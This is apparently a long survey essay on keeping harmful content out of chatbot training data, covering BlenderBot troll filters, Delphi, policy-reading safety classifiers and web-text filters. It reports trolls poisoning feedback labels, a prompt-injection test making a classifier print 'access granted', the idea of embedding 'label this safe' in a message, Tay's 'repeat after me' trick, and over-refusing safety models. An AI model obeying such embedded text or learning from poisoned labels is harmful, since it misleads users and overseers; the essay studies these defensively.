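The filters learn what is harmful only from the users whose honesty is in doubt, and they treat disagreement with the general pattern as a sign of trolling. This works when most of the labels for a given kind of message are right. Gaslight trolls supply all the disguised hostility in the training set and label all of it safe, so the classifier has no correct labels for it to learn from. If a tenth of the helpers' messages are unsafe, as in the original pool, the 200 training messages include about ten harmful ones labeled correctly and a hundred labeled incorrectly. The classifier then predicts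 "safe" for disguised hostility, which matches the trolls' labels and makes the trolls look trustworthy. Per-example removal caught only 12% of the trolls' messages, and most of the messages it deleted were not theirs.

One result doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Per-user removal caught 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and deleted no good ones, yet it ended with the highest error, 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the mixture of difficult messages and lopsided labels may be part of the problem, but they don't explain why removing so much bad data would raise the error.

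They also ran a small test on real conversations, using 527 human messages from BlenderBot 3's website that crowdworkers had rated. This time they scored the messages with an existing safety classifier trained on outside data. Taking the user's other messages into account again identified poor messages more accurately than judging each one alone. This makes sense because Shuster and colleagues had found that people who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another. But the test measured only detection, and nobody trained a chatbot on the result.

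### What BlenderBot 3x gained

Meta trained BlenderBot 3x in 2023. Xu and colleagues first built a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people would rate a reply good or bad. They used it to label the bot's past replies, then trained the chatbot to imitate the good ones and avoid the bad ones, and repeated the process three times.

Tests of the reward model show how much the troll filter contributed. Training on users' thumbs up and down gave an accuracy of 80.7%. Removing the feedback of users who disagreed too often with the model's predictions raised this to 82.0%. Training on crowdworkers' ratings instead gave 88.8%, and combining the two sources gave 89.2%. Training on fewer than 2,000 paid ratings was enough to do slightly better than training on all of the users' more than 94,000 clicks. On real feedback, filtering by user helped a little, and buying a trusted set of labels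 helped much more. The filters also lacked trusted labels against the gaslight trolls.

For the full-size model, the researchers dropped the good replies from any conversation partner who had sent unsafe messages but kept the bad replies as examples of what not to say. A hostile user could therefore still influence BlenderBot 3x, but only through those examples.

Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses good, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and the share they called inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. The comparison used 213 conversations that the researchers had already judged safe, so it shows only how the model responded to polite users. Users of the website also liked more of the new model's replies (3.47% against 2.12%), though they flagged more of them as nonsensical or repetitive. Xu and colleagues did not train a full-size version without the user filter, so it is unknown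 how much the filter contributed to the gain.

Tests on a smaller version of the model suggest that learning from good and bad replies does not by itself make a chatbot safe with hostile users. In the most adversarial conversations, 64.2% of the model's replies were safe before this training and 59.8% were safe after it. The researchers then taught the model to answer unsafe messages with a stock request to change the subject. That made 99.4% of its replies safe, but the model began to use the line in harmless conversations too, much as Zo had, and its overall quality score fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. They fixed this by varying the wording, mentioning the topic at hand, and training the model not to use the line when the conversation was safe. Safety was then 99.6% and quality returned to 90.4%, by the researchers' automatic measures.

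### Is it fair to discard everything a person says?

The case for judging the user is that abusive messages tend to come from the same people and that the penalty is mild. A troll's borderline messages are more likely to be bad than a helper's. Nobody has a right to teach a chatbot that Hitler was a good president. A person whom the filter excludes from training can still use the chatbot, and loses only a tiny influence over the next version.

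But the adversarial group includes people who were testing the bot's limits, and developers need their feedback to make a model safer. Xu and colleagues found that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations seemed genuine. Likes in those conversations were less reliable than in standard ones, but still useful. Crowdworkers rated 80.9% of the liked replies good, compared with 91.7% in standard conversations.

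A more serious problem is that judging people by their flagged messages can magnify a classifier's bias, such as the bias Hartmann and colleagues found against messages that merely name a minority. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of most people's acceptable messages but 10% of those from people who often write about their own minority group. A filter that judges each message separately loses only those messages, but one that removes every user with more than five flags in 100 messages does much more damage. If the errors are independent, it removes about 1.5% of the first group and 94% of the second, even when everything they wrote was acceptable. Judging people over many messages tends to average out random errors but compounds systematic ones, so the model learns almost nothing from the people whom the classifier wrongly flags most often.

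The combined method and the soft score reduce this danger only if their settings allow good messages from users with poor records. A developer could also have people check a sample of the excluded users, and compare exclusion rates across groups, before training on the remaining data. Ju and colleagues also mention, but did not test, letting trusted users police the others, as Wikipedia's editors do with vandalism.

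Any filter of this kind also has to link a person's messages over time, so the more a company separates conversations from accounts to protect its users, the harder it is to identify trolls. A troll can also open a new account, and a system that distrusts new accounts for that reason would shut out honest newcomers too.

### Training on conversations since 2025

Learning from users, an experiment for Meta in 2022, is now normal commercial practice. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all of them appear to train on users' chats by default. Some keep the chats indefinitely. Anthropic used to train on chats only if the user had switched the setting on, but since September 2025 it has done so unless the user switches it off (Wheeler, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, 2025).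 According to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Anthropic had been the last major provider not to train on chats by default.

OpenAI says it may train on an entire conversation if a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, even if that user has opted out of training. Anthropic's five-year retention period covers feedback as well as chats.

The companies say much less about how they screen this material, and what they say concerns privacy. OpenAI's help page mentions only steps to reduce the amount of personal information. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* describes one such tool, Privacy Filter, which is meant to distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. Anthropic's tools for sensitive data serve the same purpose. OpenAI mentions its hate-speech filter only for web pages, not chats. None of these documents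 explains what happens to the conversations of people who try to teach the model something vile. The companies may well have good filters for these conversations, but outsiders have no figures like Meta's to judge them by.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which shares two authors with the BlenderBot 3x work, Jin, Xu and colleagues trained a model on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In about a quarter of the messages, users tried again after an unsatisfactory answer and hinted at what was wrong. The researchers had a model use these hints to rewrite the answer, then trained on the improved version. They kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, and dropped any rewrite that scored lower than the original answer. They call quality filtering essential. However, their score reflects what each user seems to like, so it offers weak protection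 against a user who likes abuse. They also applied a general quality filter, and they say that attempts to break a model's rules need careful handling.

Researchers disagree about whether the feedback is worth using. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on it improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one, and concluded that the signal is noisy. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the AI models used as judges are part of the problem. They had two models revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without the user's comment. The larger model fixed 89% of the problems with the comment and 70% without it, and the smaller one fixed 53% and 26%. Yet when only the revision that used the comment had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision in 34% of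 cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. These figures are approximate, because human checkers often disagreed with the automatic verdict on whether a problem had been fixed.

If the finding holds, it is a problem for every filter that relies on a model over a user. Such a filter deletes feedback that conflicts with the model's judgement, which includes trolls' lies but also corrections of mistakes that the model cannot detect. Some sincere feedback is also unsuitable for general training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should have been vegan. An AI model classified only 47.9% of the feedback they collected as applicable to everyone who asks the same question. The rest may be more useful as saved notes about individual users, but a system would have to decide again how far to trust the source of each note.

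## Delphi and policy-reading classifiers: teaching a machine what is unethical

In the BlenderBot 3 tests, a trusted set of labels helped more than filtering out unreliable users. A developer can get such labels by collecting people's judgements and training a model to imitate them. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, is a prominent attempt to teach a model right and wrong this way. A developer can also write down what counts as harmful and have a model apply the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, applies a written policy that its user supplies.

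### What Delphi learned from

Delphi takes a short description of an act and returns a verdict. *Delphi* (2021), the paper that introduced it, points out that helping a friend is generally good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. A rule in favour of helping friends would need an exception for this case and for many others. The researchers hoped a model could learn the exceptions from enough examples.

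*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the examples used to train Delphi, a collection called the Commonsense Norm Bank. It holds 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States. The researchers converted four existing datasets into questions and answers, and some 1.5 million items come from one of them, a collection of rules of thumb about social behaviour. The bank contains far fewer than 1.7 million independent opinions, because software made many of the items by rewording others. For example, it turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and supplied the answer "no, it is kind".

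Delphi judges both statements and situations. It agrees or disagrees with a statement, answering "women cannot be scientists" with "no, women can". It classifies a situation as good, bad or neutral (for matters of personal choice), and adds a phrase such as "it is irresponsible".

About 28,000 items, drawn from social media posts, are directly relevant to content filtering. In each, the act to judge is saying what the post says. A model trained on them can in principle screen text as well as behaviour.

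Delphi scored 92.8% on examples held back from training, against 79.5% for GPT-4, which had no special training for the task. Delphi's score is based on 1,000 examples, with three crowdworkers voting on whether each answer was plausible. An answer can be plausible without being right, and the test examples came from the same bank as the training examples, which gave Delphi an advantage over GPT-4.

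Jiang and colleagues also tried Delphi as part of other systems. After further training on 100 examples of hate speech, it beat the two models it was built from by at least 4% on one benchmark and 6% on another. The researchers did not compare it with a dedicated hate-speech classifier. In another experiment, a language model proposed several sentences for a story and Delphi picked the most morally positive. Readers rated the resulting stories 12% to 31% higher for kindness, fairness and similar qualities than stories produced by other methods, with no loss in writing quality.

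### How wording changed the verdict

Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. These distinctions depend on small changes in wording, but Delphi's answers also shift with changes that should not matter. When Carnegie Council asked about spending money on Christmas presents for one's own children, Delphi rated $15 reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Nautilus found that Delphi rated "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable.

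In worse failures, a favourable ending to a prompt could lead Delphi to approve of an atrocity, as in "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Visitors to the website soon got it to give racist and sexist verdicts too. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, followed by terms that users had to accept before asking anything. GeekWire reported that the institute was changing how it reviewed public releases.

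To test Delphi for one kind of bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. Most of the errors were about poor people and people from regions in conflict. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the error rate dropped to 0.2%.

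One explanation is that the original sentence is ambiguous. Someone who denies that North Koreans have a certain right may be describing the country accurately. Delphi's training did not separate statements about how the world is from statements about how it ought to be, so a filter built on Delphi might mistake a report of injustice for support of that injustice.

The researchers tried two repairs. First, they had crowdworkers correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions from the website, many of them about race or gender, and trained a new version on the corrected answers. The new version disagreed with 0.7% of the original human-rights statements.

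The second repair, Delphi-Hybrid, added written rules. It rephrases a situation, splits it into parts, and runs Delphi on each version and part. It also applies ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then looks for contradictions among the verdicts and chooses the answer that leaves the fewest unresolved. Delphi alone classified "mass genocide for greater good" as "neutral". The hybrid, which also evaluated "mass genocide" on its own and applied the rule against killing, classified it as "negative". Its accuracy rose by 3.7% on a set of deliberately provocative questions and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

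The project began by learning ethics from examples and later added rules. Olson's *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* gives a general reason for adding rules: a system that learns all its norms from other people behaves ethically only if they happen to teach it good ones.

### From description to prescription

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive because it predicts what certain people would say about an act, as an opinion poll might. They release the data without endorsing the judgements in it.

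Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a system like Delphi cannot stay descriptive. Where a poll would report that 80% of respondents disapprove of an action, Delphi labels the action wrong, even in situations nobody was polled about. Such a verdict is prescriptive because it ranks some actions above others.

Their second objection is to averaging people's moral judgements. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can come very close because the ox has a weight and individual errors tend to cancel out. Talat and colleagues deny that moral questions have an answer of this kind. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn the prejudice as a moral fact. A model trained on the majority opinion of an earlier century might have defended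 slavery. Views on slavery changed because people argued with the majority, but nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible.

They also object that the training data mixes morality with other matters. For example, Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is unwise but hardly unethical. They conclude that such a model is "unsafe at any accuracy", because higher accuracy would only mean matching the crowd's judgments more closely.

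In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They say that Delphi is not ready to guide people's decisions, that it reflects a narrow slice of the American population, and that learned judgements need correction by principles of justice. They take this last idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who first proposed looking for patterns in people's moral judgements and later argued that principles must sometimes overrule them. But they also defend learning from examples, arguing that a researcher who writes the rules imposes their own values on everyone, while using many people's judgements of simple cases dilutes any one person's influence. They add that people agree on many moral questions, even across cultures.

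This reply works less well for a filter than for a research tool that people consult and then ignore. Once software uses Delphi's prediction to drop a sentence from a story, as the story experiment did, or a message from a training set, the prediction becomes a rule, whatever its makers intended. But a developer can't wait for society to finish debating before deciding whether to keep a message. Talat and colleagues suggest building safety measures for particular dangers, as engineers did with seat belts, without asking a machine to reason about ethics. A filter for a particular harm could be such a measure, provided people can find out what it forbids and object.

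### What a majority label leaves out

Delphi's lead author and lead critic later gave a joint talk, *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality* (Jiang and Talat, 2023). Jiang's half illustrates a problem with averaging people's moral judgments. If one person thinks it is good to lie to protect a friend's feelings and another thinks it is bad, their average is neutral. Two people who don't care whether someone wears a blue shirt also average out to neutral. A model trained on these averages learns to treat moral conflict and indifference as the same thing.

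How often people disagree depends on the question. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers judged each post safe or unsafe, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

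A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance is important when harm is rare, because two people who each flag 2.7% of posts at random will agree about 95% of the time.

Two of the researchers then looked at posts that two AI models had labeled differently, and each chose the better decision. Kappa for their agreement was only 0.27. When one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, the researchers agreed in 40% of cases. They were colleagues who had worked with the same policy, so members of the public might well disagree more.

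Some disagreement is between groups. Jiang's half of the talk describes a study in which 613 people of varied backgrounds said whether they agreed with values that GPT-4 had attached to various situations. They agreed 83% of the time, and overall agreement did not differ significantly between groups. But liberals were 78% more likely than conservatives to accept efficiency as a reason to redistribute rich people's land, and conservatives were 63% more likely than liberals to accept personal responsibility as a reason not to give people things for free. An average over many topics can therefore hide large differences on a few. The study was about values, so it doesn't show how much these groups would differ over whether a text is harmful.

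When a developer reduces such differences to one label, a model's score depends partly on who happened to do the labeling. Suppose 70% of people would call a certain joke harmful. A panel of three people chosen at random and deciding by majority vote will label it harmful 78% of the time and acceptable 22% of the time. A model that always gives the majority view of the whole population would therefore score only 78% on jokes like this one, and the missing 22% would be due to the random choice of panel rather than a fault in the model.

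A high score can be just as misleading. If everyone in a group that makes up 10% of the population finds a phrase degrading and nobody else does, a random panel of three will call it acceptable by majority vote 97% of the time. A model that learns to call such phrases acceptable will score about 97% accuracy on them while contradicting everyone in the group.

Developers can instead keep the individual votes, which lets each service set its own threshold. A service for children might block a text if two out of ten people object, while an archive might require nine. Developers can also check whether the objectors belong to the same group. Somebody still has to choose the raters and the threshold.

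### Classifiers that read a policy

Delphi's norms are spread through its weights, so changing one requires collecting new examples and retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer changes a rule by editing a page of text. OpenAI published two versions that anyone can download and run, 120b and the smaller 20b.

The developer gives the model a policy and a piece of text. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a label. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts:

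1. **Instructions** on what to do and what form the answer should take.
2. **Definitions** of the important terms.
3. **Criteria** for what breaks the policy and what doesn't.
4. **Examples**, four to six of them, close to the line between the two.

OpenAI suggests a policy length of 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 English words. The model can handle about 10,000 tokens, but too much detail may confuse it. OpenAI also advises against words like "generally" and "usually". The policy should state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. The model can answer with just 0 or 1, the number of the broken rule, or a label with a short explanation.

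A sample policy on dangerous challenges for teenagers shows how a rule can take context into account. It permits a news report about injuries from a viral challenge if the report gives no detail that a reader could copy. It forbids a message that makes the same challenge sound fun, though the two might contain the same keywords.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with three others. These include Safety Reasoner, which is OpenAI's internal policy-reading model, and gpt-oss-120b, the general model from which OpenAI made the larger safeguard model.

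| Model | Correct on every policy at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The scores in the first column understate the model's accuracy on individual policies, because OpenAI gave it several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, but if there were ten and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score 46%. Still, a developer who needs to apply several policies at once should expect mistakes, and according to the guide, each additional policy lowers accuracy slightly.

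OpenAI admits that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than the policy reader. It recommends the policy reader when a subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when a developer has too few examples to train one, or when a well-explained label matters more than speed. The policy reader is slow and uses a lot of computing power. According to Maginative, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI reduces the load by using small, fast classifiers to select which texts the policy reader checks, so the policy reader never sees the harmful texts they miss.

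OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. Even if an explanation seems sensible, an inspector can't be sure that it describes how the model reached its label.

Hostile text is another problem. In one test, a user's message tried to make the model print "access granted" against its instructions. The attempt failed 73% of the time with the larger safeguard model and 51% with the smaller one. Both did worse than the general models they came from. OpenAI considers this less important because the safeguard models are not meant to chat with users. But a filter often has to judge text from strangers, and a troll could include a sentence telling the classifier to label the message safe. The test used a chat setting, so it does not measure how often this would work on a classifier.

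Other companies and researchers have since built policy readers. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact model that also handles images and several languages. The classifier in *LPG* (2026) infers the writer's intent before checking the rules, then names the rules that the text breaks. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed by leaving out the written reasoning. Their model receives the task and label definitions with each text and assigns all the labels in one step. It scores about as well as models 23 to 90 times its size and responds up to 17 times faster.

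### Written rules against past decisions

Majumdar and colleagues compared rules with examples by giving general-purpose models either Bluesky's written policy or a selection of its past moderation decisions. They liken the two approaches to legal systems based on codes and on precedent. Unlike Delphi, which was trained on its examples, these models only read the examples along with each post.

On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 60 with the written policy and 59 with the examples. Only 2.7% of these posts, about 27, were harmful by the researchers' labels, which is too few for a one-point difference to mean anything. With the policy, Gemini flagged about 33 posts, of which about 18 were harmful. Bluesky's own moderation had flagged about three, all correctly.

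The level of detail in the policy mattered more. When the models had only the names and short definitions of the forbidden categories, they flagged far too many posts. Adding specific rules and exceptions cut the number of flagged posts roughly in half and raised F1 by up to 25%. Using examples also cost 2.7 times as much as using the written policy for Gemini and 32 times as much for GPT-5.6.

Even the written policy is expensive to apply at scale. Running Gemini on the 4,000 posts cost $26 to $49, depending on the policy's length. At that rate, screening the 1.14 billion posts that the researchers collected from Bluesky in ten months would cost about $7 million to $14 million.

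The test did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, but it included Shieldstral, another safety model designed to follow different policies. Given Bluesky's policy, Shieldstral flagged 34% of the random posts, while the general model it came from flagged 10%. Specialized safety training may make a model too quick to flag text as harmful, even when the policy it is given allows that text.

Written rules also required judgement. Two models given the same policy disagreed about a vulgar message that insulted both Christ and the reader. One classified it as intolerant because it attacked Christian belief, the other as rude because of its language. When asked to cite the rules behind their decisions, each model cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules.

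Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object to the whole approach. A written instruction influences a language model but cannot guarantee what it will do, and the model's developer may have given it other instructions that take priority. They worry even more about what happens to a community that hands its rules to a model. Volunteer moderators discuss hard cases, hear appeals and revise the rules as their community changes. If a model takes over, people may start to rewrite the rules to suit it, and the moderators lose the experience they used to decide which rules to change. Neumann and colleagues would let models assist human decisions but not replace them.

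Their objection recalls Talat and colleagues' case against Delphi, but a written policy answers part of that case. As long as the policy is published, people can read it, find the sentence they disagree with and demand a change. This applies whether the author is a company, a community or a government, as with the 31 risks listed in China's standard for generative AI. A written policy doesn't fully replace examples, however. OpenAI recommends including some in the policy, and the model learned what words like "demeaning" mean from text before it saw any rule.

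### A slur in a victim's testimony

Suppose a user tells an assistant that a man on the bus spat at her feet and called her a slur, which she quotes. She wants to report him, and the assistant has to decide whether to save a note. A week later, she asks it to help her write a statement for the police. The outcomes below are inferred from how each method works and have not been tested.

A word rule blocks the note because it contains the slur. A week later it also blocks the draft statement, although the man's exact words may be the most important evidence in it. If the user had written the slur with an asterisk, both might have passed.

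Delphi judges acts, so software would first have to decide which act to ask about. For example, a note might record that a man called the user a slur. A filter that asked about "calling a woman a slur", which is bad, would discard the note because of what the man did. It would keep the note if it asked about "telling someone that a man called me a slur", which is presumably fine. The outcome depends on a choice of wording that neither the user nor an inspector would see.

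A developer with a policy reader could write something like this:

- **Definitions.** An attack uses a slur to demean a person or group. Testimony reports that someone else used it.
- **Storing.** Do not store attacks. Store testimony, but replace the slur with "a racial slur" unless the user asks to keep the exact words.
- **Repeating.** Quote the slur only to the user who reported it, and only when the exact words serve a purpose, such as a police statement. Never put it in a public post.
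- **Unclear cases.** If it is unclear who is speaking, store nothing and ask the user.

| Method | What it stores | What it lets the assistant repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Word rule | Nothing | Nothing containing the slur, even in the police statement |
| Learned moral judgement | Everything or nothing, depending on how the software phrases the question | Unpredictable, for the same reason |
| Written policy | The incident, without the slur unless the user wants it kept | The slur in her private statement, but not in public |

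The written policy gives the best result here, partly because it has separate rules for storing and repeating. Some web-text filters use a third label between harmless and harmful, which would also suit testimony better than a yes-or-no label.

The policy is weakest where it depends on the writer's intent. A troll can write, "A man shouted this at me, please post it exactly as he said it," followed by a paragraph of abuse. Users played the same trick on Tay with "repeat after me". The text alone may not distinguish the trick from honest testimony, so a model can only guess what the writer wants. The ban on public posts doesn't depend on that guess. The software can check whether it is about to fill in a private draft or publish a message, so it can refuse to publish the abuse even when the model has misjudged the writer's intent.

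## Removing hateful and sexual text from web data

A model that reads a written policy can consider context, but it is slow, and a pretraining collection may hold billions of web pages. Developers have therefore mostly screened web text with faster tools, such as word lists and small classifiers. These tools affect whose writing a model learns from, and researchers disagree about whether removing offensive text makes a model safer.

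### C4's word list

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In 2020 researchers at Google released C4, a cleaned collection of English text from that archive. They removed offensive text with a blocklist called the List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene and Otherwise Bad Words, often called the Shutterstock list.

Google released C4 both with and without the filtering, so outsiders could check what the filter had removed. Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited the collection in 2021. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, who later tested the filter's word list, the audit linked the filtering to a loss of terms that name groups vulnerable to discrimination. One likely reason is that many listed words have innocent uses. "Sex", one of the list's most frequent matches in web text, appears in pornography but also in sex education and articles about sex discrimination.

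Rathi and Radford (2026) cite the audit in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* when discussing a related problem. A filter that deletes whole documents discards a lot of good text, because unwanted words often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

### Harmful pages and pages about harm

A word list can't distinguish a page that promotes self-harm from one that helps people recover from it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) therefore use three labels. A page is "toxic" if it promotes harm, "topical" if it discusses a harmful subject without promoting it, and "safe" if it has nothing to do with the harm. They label each page separately for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Under illegal activities, an introduction to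 ethical hacking is topical and a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic. They want developers to remove toxic pages and keep topical ones, because a model needs topical pages to handle sensitive subjects.

Their first classifier, TTP, is a prompt containing the definitions, some examples and an instruction for OpenAI's GPT-4o to label a page. To test it, two experts labelled 491 web pages. They agreed fairly well, scoring 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. TTP identified toxic pages with 87% precision and 79% recall. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google, had 80% precision but only 51% recall, partly because its training covered fewer kinds of harm.

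TTP was much better at finding sexual content (89% precision, 87% recall) than hate and violence (73% and 61%). Mendu and colleagues attribute the gap to pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it, which pose the same difficulty as the slur in a victim's testimony.

The researchers then trained HarmFormer, a much smaller model, on about 250,000 pages labelled by TTP. HarmFormer has an F1 of 85, against 83 for TTP, but the scores are not comparable because HarmFormer's test treats TTP's labels as correct. Its score therefore measures how closely it imitates GPT-4o, including GPT-4o's mistakes. On hate and violence, it found only 44% of the pages that TTP had labelled toxic. On OpenAI's moderation test set, which has independent labels, TTP scored 80, HarmFormer 73 and Perspective 66.

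Mendu and colleagues also ran TTP on a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer collection.

| Collection | Toxic, all kinds | Topical, all kinds | Toxic, sexual | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

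The share of toxic sexual pages in C4 is less than a quarter of that in Common Crawl, but the share of toxic pages on hate and violence is no lower. We would expect this because the list of words used to filter C4 is largely sexual, although C4's other cleaning steps also changed the mix. FineWeb is almost as toxic overall as Common Crawl.

In C4, about nine pages discuss hate or violence for every one that promotes it. A filter that removed every page on these subjects would mostly discard news, history and arguments against hatred.

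All these percentages depend on GPT-4o's labels. If TTP wrongly labelled 1% of acceptable pages toxic, nearly half of the 2.1% of C4 pages it labelled toxic would be mistakes. Mendu and colleagues did not train a language model on the filtered pages, so their study doesn't measure how filtering affects a model.

### Seven filters and the people they remove

The 55 technical reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed describe eight ways of keeping harmful text out. Some developers used only trusted sources, such as Wikipedia and books. Others started from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, or kept pages that resembled a high-quality sample. Some targeted the harmful text directly with toxicity classifiers, word lists or lists of banned websites. A few projects asked people to choose websites or write examples, and some reports refer only to the developer's own safety policy.

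The developers of early models such as Google's BERT did not consider harmful text. After influential criticism in 2021, some developers published their filters and even their data. Most recent reports offer little detail. Exceptions include the report on Dolma, an open dataset whose developers checked their toxicity classifier on different English dialects.

To find out whom the filters affect, Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive, each with about 103,000 English documents. Software picked out people's names and matched them to a database of 10.8 million people that records gender and origin. An average sample contained 128,025 mentions of these people, 79% of them men. The researchers then applied seven filters and counted the mentions each removed. "Post-colonial" here includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

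| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
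| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering for harm makes vulnerable groups less visible in training data. Their results support this for women, who lost a larger share of their mentions than men under all five harm filters. The results show no consistent pattern by origin, since the Shutterstock list removed fewer mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same gender, while the Hatebase list removed more.

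Part of the gender gap comes from the filters working as intended. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was "pornographic actor", although it is not among their five most common occupations in the samples. The occupations removed for men were much the same as those in the unfiltered text. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such passages may not be a bad thing, but point out that it still makes particular groups rarer in the data.

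By the table's figures, the Shutterstock list lowers women's share of all mentions only slightly, from about 21.5% to 21.2%. The imbalance already in the web text is far greater than what the filter adds. But the test covers only people well known enough to be in the database. It can't detect the loss of words such as "lesbian" or "Muslims", or of ordinary people's writing, so it doesn't contradict the 2021 audit of C4.

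The filters also differed in what they flagged. The Shutterstock list mostly matched words about sex and nudity, while the Hatebase list matched words such as "slave" and "blacks". Hatebase's five most common matches also included the harmless phrase "married to". Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649. Profanity-check flagged about 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged.

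The two similarity filters could not replace the harm filters, because they slightly raised the concentration of harmful text. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged as harmful. The Reddit filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, try to keep the information in harmful pages without the harmful presentation. Their method has four steps:

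1. **Score.** GPT-4o-mini gives sample pages a score from 0 (safe) to 5. Two cheaper classifiers then score the rest of the collection. The higher of their two scores counts, which favours recall over precision.
2. **Rewrite.** Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrites harmful pages in forms such as podcasts and classroom lessons, explaining why the subject is sensitive. The result is a collection of 100 billion tokens, or very roughly 75 billion words.
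3. **Refuse.** Software turns pages that score 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the assistant declines and explains why. It then turns these conversations into articles that teach a moral lesson.
4. **Tag.** Software inserts a special marker at random points in unsafe text, in 5% of the positions. When the finished model writes, a procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards the half that the marker is most likely to follow.

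One example in the paper begins with a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page describes two of the Black victims still hanging and the third on the ground. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and connects them with racism. The conversation adds the moral context that the page lacked, but the printed excerpt omits the place, the date and the number of victims.

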